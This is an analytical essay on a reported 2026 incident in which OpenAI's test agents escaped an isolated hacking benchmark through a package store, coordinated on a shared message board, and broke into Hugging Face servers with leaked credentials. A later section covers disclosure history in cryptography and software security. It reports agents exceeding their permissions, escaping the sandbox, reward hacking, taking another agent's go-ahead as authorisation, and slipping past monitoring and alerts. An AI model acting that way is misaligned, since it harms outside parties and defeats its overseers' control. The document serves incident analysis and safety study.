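In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Prompt injection needs an attacker, but nobody was attacking these agents. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts of the breach, which makes it a good case for asking whether better technology or a better-run company would have prevented it.

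OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and concentrated on how the agents behaved. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's response from the investigation, so most of what the public knows about decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

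### Signs in May and June

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory did have an internet connection.

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying, and attempted unsuccessfully to break through Artifactory to reach the files. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. They didn't need to exploit a software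 flaw to do this, because they could use the credentials OpenAI had given them all for installing packages.

By 26 May, agents had used a real flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly thanks to information on the board. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July breach, but agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

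On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool alerted staff to a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the response, although responders had identified the board eight days before the July investigation began.

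### The breach and its discovery

Less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it again. They started a new message board on 8 July. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers, take full control of at least one, and copy four private code repositories. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

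The agents did not need to break into Hugging Face to get the answers. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the code that proves success on any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

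Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

OpenAI's investigation started with a separate attack on OpenAI itself. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained control of a machine underneath their isolated environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested both companies were looking at the same attack. OpenAI made its involvement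 public on 21 July.

The agents' attack on OpenAI did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done. However, Hugging Face had independently found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its records and might have used it to trace the attack.

### Five failures and the decisions behind them

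The breach required several things to go wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, acknowledges gaps in monitoring and in how staff escalated early warnings, as well as software flaws.

| Failure | Technical cause | Decision behind it | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flaw | Weaknesses in Artifactory, unknown to its maker, let agents send requests to the internet through it | OpenAI let test agents use a shared service that was itself online, and reconnected it after the July repair | A package store with no internet connection, filled in advance |
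| Safeguards switched off for testing | The tests ran without filters that block dangerous hacking, or a second model to review risky actions | OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do | A check on actions outside the assigned target, even with the filters off |
| Monitoring not running | No software read these agents' reasoning for signs of trouble | OpenAI had focused such monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents | Monitoring of every test in which agents use tools |
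| The unheeded alert | The tool raised an alert while the run carried on | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run | A rule that staff pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false |
| Training that rewarded exploits | Automatic graders sometimes rewarded a result without regard to how the agent had obtained it | OpenAI trained on so many tasks that, it says, staff could not easily ensure that every one worked | Graders that check the method and reward an agent for stopping, though how well this would work is uncertain |

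OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, because a test with them on would partly measure the filters instead of the model's skill. But that reason does not apply to monitoring, since software can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without interfering with the agent's attempts.

OpenAI could also have closed the route through Artifactory before the breach without any new technology. On 20 July it blocked all outgoing traffic from the research environment, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. It could have done the same on 5 July, when responders already knew that agents had taken over the service, though this would have slowed research because many tasks need software packages.

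### Whether monitoring would have caught the agents earlier

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which an AI model reads an agent's reasoning and actions, would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, which was "potentially outside intended scope".

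The claim calls for caution because, during the investigation, OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the breach. Monitors would not have this advantage against a new kind of misbehaviour. The result also hasn't been publicly confirmed by anyone outside the company.

A page to the security team also helps only if someone acts on it. The June alert came 14 days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, and the internal team's sighting came about 46 days before. An extra day's warning is modest by comparison. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule may therefore do more good than the monitor itself. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

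Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new security measures, including the monitoring, add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The extra computing helps explain why a company might have monitored only some of its agents, though by the end of July it would have seemed worthwhile.

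### What employees said about test monitoring

Two OpenAI employees had warned senior executives about this gap months before the breach, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September. In emails that its reporters saw, the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

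Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it continued to improve its security practices as models became more capable, but recognised "a need to move faster".

These warnings are more relevant to the breach than the complaints Reuters reported about staff having too much access to code, because OpenAI has since confirmed that it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the tests involved. But the employees are anonymous, and the newspaper doesn't say exactly what monitoring they wanted. If they asked for software to read the agents' reasoning, the executives rejected something close to the measure OpenAI now says would have helped. The connection is much weaker if they wanted better records of test results.

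### The case for ordinary security lapses

Many of the weaknesses the agents exploited would have worried a security engineer twenty years ago. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, ran a service that connected isolated systems to the internet, and left a publicly known operating system flaw unpatched on the machine that agents took over on 19 July. Hugging Face's users had left working credentials where anyone could find them. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about security.

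If this explanation is right, OpenAI mostly needs to apply existing practice. OpenAI writes that the fundamentals, such as isolation and giving each system only the access it needs, are as important as ever.

The explanation is less convincing for flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July, told JFrog about the flaw and tightened access, which is roughly what a competent security team should do. The agents found another way out almost immediately. Fixing flaws one at a time will often fail against hundreds of agents that can search for new ones and share what they find. Cutting the connection would have worked better, because the agents could not have reached the internet through Artifactory even if it had other flaws. This supports the engineers' preference for removing a whole class of problems, but it also means that ordinary good patching was not enough.

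### The case for poor management under pressure

Staff could have intervened in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July without better technology. Someone needed to tell the right person, who then needed to stop the tests until OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI concedes in its August post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though its technical report says only that they "could have".

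The sequence resembles the drift that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, but the cause may have been different. NASA's engineers knew about the earlier damage. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and responders came across it in June, but the leaders in charge in July apparently knew about neither sighting. It seems more likely that OpenAI's staff did not pass on what they knew than that the company had grown used to danger.

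The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they would have expected some activity that looked like hacking, and a network scan may not have stood out. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff receive. Their decision was an understandable mistake if they receive hundreds a week and nearly all are harmless, but it is much harder to excuse if such alerts are rare.

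Judging by the employees' emails, pressure to release products may also have contributed. But METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. A release deadline therefore can't have been the direct reason OpenAI left the research model unmonitored, though it might have been an indirect one if OpenAI built the shared test systems in a hurry.

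Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, told The New York Times that the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI. He blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but added that other AI companies were not much better. If he is right, replacing OpenAI's managers with a competitor's might not help much.

### The case for a failure of alignment

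Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. In the alignment explanation, access controls and alerts matter less than the fact that hundreds of agents would attack another company's servers.

Training appears to have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test system, copied the original and received a reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

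The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. METR reports that the instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the start of the attack quickly joined in. One agent paused, noting that nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A few agents refused, and one called the attack clearly unethical.

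Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic" when it is not. He would presumably expect well-run containment to limit the damage from such models without making them trustworthy. Some of OpenAI's own findings support this view, because similar behaviour appeared in different training runs, by different routes and in more than one model. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

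OpenAI's best reply is a later experiment. Giving models the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If simple measures have such a large effect, alignment is at least partly manageable with existing tools. But OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction in the 1,200 that used the message board would leave 12, and it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the Hugging Face credentials. The real reduction might be larger, since many agents joined only after finding others already at work.

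The tasks were also part of the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent was therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report that a task was impossible without penalty, might have prevented much of the cheating without any advance in alignment research.

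OpenAI says that the research model was still in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. If agents earned rewards by using them, the failure to act in May let the behaviour become more ingrained. Better management might then have made the model itself safer, as well as better guarded. OpenAI has found that training reinforced such behaviour, but it has not shown how much staff would have reduced it by intervening in May.

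A better-run OpenAI with the same technology would probably have stopped the tests in June and avoided this breach. A properly closed network would probably also have prevented it, even if staff had ignored every alert. This is evidence that institutions can matter as much as technical controls, but not that they are the main limit on security. It is only one case, and neither change would have removed the agents' tendency to attack.

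### Incidents at other companies

The New York Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. The four companies have different managers, so if the same cause recurred in these cases, it would be harder to blame on OpenAI alone.

Misconfiguration seems to explain some of the breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to discover new flaws to get out, although the decision to connect Artifactory to the internet gave them a place to look for those flaws.

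OpenAI ran both the tests and Artifactory itself, so the Hugging Face breach does not fit well with the explanation that a shared contractor spread one mistake to several companies. Shared tests could also spread a problem between companies. Outside researchers made ExploitGym, and METR cites their estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Any company that uses the test without removing those tasks may encourage its agents to cheat. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

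Late discovery is the clearest recurring failure. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, about three months after the earliest tests involved. Companies can't report a breach until they notice it, so faster reporting would first require better monitoring.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes more cases that emerged in late September, including a breach of an Australian government website, attempts to hack US government sites and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had posted online. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The Australian case is a reason not to treat all this as a problem of laboratory tests, because people who use a government service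 have no say in how an AI company trains its agents. It is weaker evidence about causes than the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI has published a detailed chronology.

### Tens of thousands of cases under review

Mills also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and some tests in which companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The New York Times counts about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems misbehaved without instruction, for example by hacking or trying to hack an organisation, or by hiding mistakes.

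The total also depends on how the investigators count. The July message board was one event, but it involved about 1,200 agents, so a reviewer who counts each agent's run would record about 1,200 cases. Companies run so many tests that even rare behaviour produces many cases. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, though most ordinary tests should produce far fewer because they don't force the model to choose between escaping and failing the task.

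A large total would still be informative if reviewers found the same behaviour across many models and tasks. Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, because it involved an unreleased model under unusual test conditions and the company has since improved its controls. Other executives and researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. By late September OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The pause suggests that OpenAI no longer considered its August measures sufficient, though it doesn't prove that they failed.

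### What a fuller public record would settle

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that he also wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

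Such records would help most with the question of alignment. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR's summary of the instructions partly fills this gap, but the full wording would show whether OpenAI clearly prohibited attacks on outside systems or only told agents how to solve the task. Training records would be even more useful. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs cause such behaviour and whether a company's planned remedies would address the cause. If researchers could remove the behaviour by retraining a model without the rewarded exploits, the problem would look much more like an ordinary engineering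 fault.

The agents' records would contain less evidence about management. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's report contains almost nothing about its employees' reasoning and asks who knew what, and when. To answer him, OpenAI would have to say whom the internal team told in May, what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and how often they received similar alerts. It would also have to publish the two employees' emails with their dates. If the internal team told nobody in May, OpenAI mainly needed a better way to pass on warnings. If it told senior managers and they let the tests continue, their judgement was at fault, and another reporting channel would not have corrected it.

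Investigators may obtain some of this before the public does. Fifteen US states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena.

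## What cryptography and software security learned about openness

Clem Delangue's request that OpenAI publish the details of the attack has long-standing precedents in cryptography and software security. Cipher designers and software vendors once relied on secrecy, but most gradually came to prefer letting strangers look for their mistakes. Supporters of the institutional view cite this history because much of the improvement came from new habits, such as inviting rivals to attack a design before anyone uses it. Those habits may not work as well for AI models.

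### Why a secret design is a poor defence

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The most famous is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change a key much more easily than it can replace a cipher. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

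Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out what the system does. Secrecy gave some protection to one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, though most attacks still succeeded. Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main protection because it makes designers overconfident and prevents outsiders from seeing the design, when they might have noticed a mistake.

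Keeping a good cipher's design secret adds little security. If an attacker has narrowed the design down to 1,000 plausible candidates, trying every key on each one takes 1,000 times as much work as trying every key on a known design. The designer could get the same benefit by adding 10 bits to the key, since each bit doubles the work and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Using the longer key takes almost no extra effort. A user whose key leaks can also change it, whereas a leaked design removes the extra protection for everyone at once.

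The Mifare Classic, a chip in many cities' travel cards, relied on a secret cipher with a 48-bit key. By 2008 researchers had reconstructed the cipher, partly by photographing the chip under a microscope, and had shown how to copy cards. Transport operators then had to replace cards already in use.

### Two open competitions and a suspected back door

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a successor to DES, the US standard cipher, whose 56-bit key had become too short. It accepted 15 designs, published them all and let rivals attack one another's work. Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, Magenta, at a conference in 1998, and cryptographers there found weaknesses almost at once. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit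 key is about four times faster than trying every key, so the attack has no practical use.

Secret review can work too. IBM designed DES in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) and strengthened it against a kind of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. But the NSA also convinced IBM that a short key was sufficient, and outsiders spent years wondering whether the agency had planted a weakness. AES raised less suspicion because anyone could read the competitors' criticisms.

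In 2016, NIST began another competition, this time for encryption that could withstand a quantum computer. One candidate, SIKE, used a method published in 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack, built on a theorem from 1997, that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

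This was a success for open review, because NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard and could drop it. Hall and colleagues add that SIKE's designers had stated their assumptions, so other cryptographers could quickly tell which related schemes to abandon. But the method behind SIKE had been public for 11 years by then, and those years of scrutiny had not proved it safe. A spy agency could have found the attack earlier and kept it secret.

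Publishing a design achieves much less if nobody acts on what reviewers find. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers that programs use to make keys. The standard contained two fixed values and did not explain where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output and work out other people's keys. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a back door. It dropped the generator from the standard the following year.

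Outsiders took about a year to find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST took another six years to act on it. The generator's critics lacked the influence that critics had in the AES competition, where NIST had 14 other designs to choose from and every competitor had a reason to complain loudly. The delay may have helped other attackers. Juniper Networks announced in 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced one of the generator's fixed values, apparently to take over the back door.

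### The early internet and the move to deadlines

The early internet had a similar gap between knowing about weaknesses and fixing them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes protocols built for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers warned about security early on. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems safer. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm to count the machines on the internet, but he lost control of it and it compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day.

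The courts convicted Morris, but the vulnerabilities remained. By 2002, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so many companies and governments depended on the network that its early flaws had become locked in. Their cost estimates are less reliable, since they put the damage at millions of dollars a year but also say that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions. Their main point, which doesn't depend on either figure, is that published warnings did little good because nobody had both the authority and a strong enough reason to change the network's design while the network was still small.

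Software vendors often ignored private warnings too. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers began sharing details of flaws through email lists such as Bugtraq. Some practised full disclosure, publishing everything about a flaw immediately. A vendor could no longer pretend the flaw didn't exist, but attackers learned of it on the same day as customers.

The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, announced in 2000 that it would normally publish after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, and Google's Project Zero team later chose 90 days. Many companies now pay people who report flaws, though Hall and colleagues note that researchers still sometimes face legal threats for reporting them.

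### How much disclosure speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing a flaw makes its vendor fix it sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and compared how quickly vendors patched public and private flaws. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), reports that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

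An increase of 137 per cent means about 2.4 times the original rate. If a vendor had the same chance of finishing a patch every day, the two results would fit an average wait of about 50 days for a private flaw and 21 days for a public one. These averages are rough because real patches don't arrive at a constant rate. Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The last finding suggests that a trusted intermediary can partly substitute for publicity.

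The effect may be less certain than these numbers make it look. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's data, which it dates to 2001 to 2003, as a simple curve and used it to cast doubt on the popular belief that publicity makes vendors act faster. But such a curve can mislead, because people may be most likely to publish the flaws that a vendor has neglected. Vendors would then look slow to fix published flaws even if publicity sped them up. Arora and colleagues tried to account for differences between flaws, but they could not choose at random which flaws were published.

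Even with a reliable estimate of patching speed, we would not know how many attacks disclosure prevents. On the rough averages above, full disclosure gives every attacker 21 days with the details, while secrecy gives 50 days to attackers who found the flaw themselves. Secrecy is safer if almost nobody else has found the flaw and more dangerous if many have. Neither average includes the time customers take to install the patch.

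### The open code that hardly anyone checked

Supporters of open-source software often quote Linus's law, named after Linux creator Linus Torvalds, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor could send a few characters and claim to have sent thousands, and the server would reply with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or keys. The flaw was in OpenSSL releases from March 2012, but nobody reported it until 2014.

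Anyone could have read OpenSSL's code. The project had very few regular developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies used its work. Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite, has warned that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. The Heartbleed flaw also fits Anderson's argument about incentives, because each company could leave the checking to somebody else. After the flaw became public, large technology companies pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

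AI tools have removed much of this shortage of reviewers. They can read code that no volunteer has time to check, and they have produced more findings than maintainers can handle.

### Flaws by the thousand in 2026

Coordinated disclosure works best when people find flaws slowly and few others know about each flaw while the vendor fixes it. AI has weakened both conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If each took four hours, the work would rise from 36 hours a month to 280, nearly two full-time jobs.

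Many early vulnerability reports produced with AI were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports at the start of 2026 because people were sending invented flaws. The reports have since become much better, but Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that good ones take longer to assess than bad ones, and that each takes hours or days. Reports rarely include a fix, though writing one is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

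The public record that Anthropic keeps of its own reports gives some idea of the backlog.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to have a patch | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The November figures, from Anthropic (2026), cover 680 open-source projects. The share of flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over that time Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Some of the unpatched flaws are recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

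Anthropic wrote in May that the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort reports and to design and deploy patches. Luta Security, which advises on disclosure, describes one bottleneck in writing patches and another in getting them installed. Writing patches faster would not help a hospital that takes months to install them.

The second problem is that other people may already know about a privately reported flaw. Torvalds complained in May that different people were finding the same Linux flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, goes further in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. He considers embargoes, the periods of silence before publication, pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same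 flaw the next day.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its repair, because an open-source project often has to change its public code before most users can install the new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, so projects need to release patches faster. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that one of Anthropic's models built such attacks from recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows. Each attack took hours and cost about $2,000.

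Duplicate discoveries do help defenders in one way. In Anderson's calculation, the defender had little chance of finding the bug an attacker had found. If both sides use the same tools, they are likely to find many of the same bugs, so each patch is more likely to stop a real attack. This helps only projects that can write and release patches quickly enough.

Several organisations are trying to reduce maintainers' workload. GitHub now requires a working demonstration with each report about its own products. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse could remove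 duplicates, but its store of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for thieves.

So coordinated disclosure still works, though it depends more than before on people who can write, test and install patches. It would work much less well if the flaws had no patches.

### Three parallels with AI, and the differences

Hall and colleagues ask what the AI community can learn from cryptography and software security. They are interested in transparency about AI in general, and only partly in protecting AI systems from attack. They draw three parallels.

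When a system is too complicated to describe completely, security engineers write a threat model, which states what the system protects against, under what conditions, and what it leaves unprotected. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have worked more on what their systems guarantee than on what they don't. A good threat model for the hospital's booking agent would state plainly that a stranger's letter might control the agent.

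The second parallel is the value of having many reviewers and an agreed way to report flaws. AI researchers now face restrictive terms of use and uncertain legal protection, much as security researchers did decades ago. The third parallel is trust, because few people can check an encryption program or an AI model, and many can't avoid systems that an employer or a government has chosen for them. Other industries use testing, certification and professional standards to address this, and Hall and colleagues think AI needs something similar.

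The third parallel is the strongest support for the institutional view here, because it holds even if AI flaws don't resemble software flaws. A patient can't inspect the booking agent any more than the hospital's encryption, and needs someone competent to have done so.

Hall and colleagues concede that AI models differ from conventional software in several ways. A program is usually separate from the private data it handles, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a developer can't always explain the model fully without exposing other people's information. It can also be unclear whom to warn about a flaw. Someone who discovers that a model has memorised private records might tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people in the records, and their interests may conflict. Developers also face harder trade-offs between privacy and performance than most security engineers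 do.

The oddest difference is that publishing how a score works may make an AI system less useful, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security. Developers train and judge models by scores, and people who know how a score works can game it. OpenAI's agents later provided an extreme example when they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

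The paper only briefly mentions the difference that matters most for AI security, which is that many AI flaws have no known fix. It does so when discussing a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security. A software company can send out a patch overnight, but nobody can do that for people's immune systems, so researchers who study dangerous pathogens have more reason to keep their findings private.

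| | A cipher such as AES | An ordinary program | An AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers study | A short mathematical description | Source code | Learned numbers, or only the model's answers |
| What counts as a flaw | An attack faster than trying every key | Behaviour that the design forbids | Often a matter of judgement |
| Usual remedy | Choose another cipher | Install a patch | Retrain the model, filter its inputs or restrict its use |
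| Who is exposed by a published attack | Everyone who uses the cipher | Everyone who has not installed the patch | Possibly users of several developers' models |

The description of AES is short enough for one expert to study in full, and cryptographers agree on what would count as breaking it. A language model has no comparable specification. A reviewer who finds an attack on a model learns something definite, but learns much less from finding none. Reviewers missed the flaw in SIKE for 11 years even though it had a precise description, so a few weeks of testing is weak evidence that a model has no flaws.

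A published attack on one model may also work on others, as some did in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. Heartbleed also affected many websites, but one small change to OpenSSL repaired the fault for all of them. Someone who finds a flaw shared by several AI models might have to warn a group of competitors, who would each need to develop and test their own defence.

Publication can still help when there is no patch. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and governments once released supposedly anonymous data, including records of what Netflix customers had watched, and how researchers then identified people in it. No method of anonymising data fully withstood their scrutiny. Nobody fixed the basic problem, but organisations became more careful about what they released, and mathematicians developed differential privacy, a way to calculate how much a release might reveal. This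 did not help the people whose records were already online, because nobody could take the data back.

Prompt injection is similar, because a hospital that knows about it can restrict its booking agent without waiting for a fix. The hospital needs to know that the attack works and how often, but not the exact wording. A jailbreak that helps someone plan an attack on the electrical grid is different, because the potential victims can't protect themselves by changing a setting. Only the developer can act on the details, so publishing them mostly helps attackers. The GAO was probably right to publish its results and withhold its prompts.

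The comparison with AES works best before a model's release. NIST could reject a weak cipher with little disruption because nobody depended on it yet, whereas the internet's designers lost that chance as the network grew. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the early internet, because developers may be able to test a model in isolation and have more control over how they deploy it. OpenAI's experience in July shows that isolation can fail, but a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model when outsiders find a serious flaw, provided it runs the model on its own servers and hasn't published the weights.

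## How far outsiders can now examine AI developers

The researchers who broke the encryption scheme SIKE didn't need permission, because its designers had published the full design. Most people who want to examine a leading AI model can only type questions into it. They need an invitation to see how the developer trains, tests and monitors the model, and the developer usually decides what they may look at and publish.

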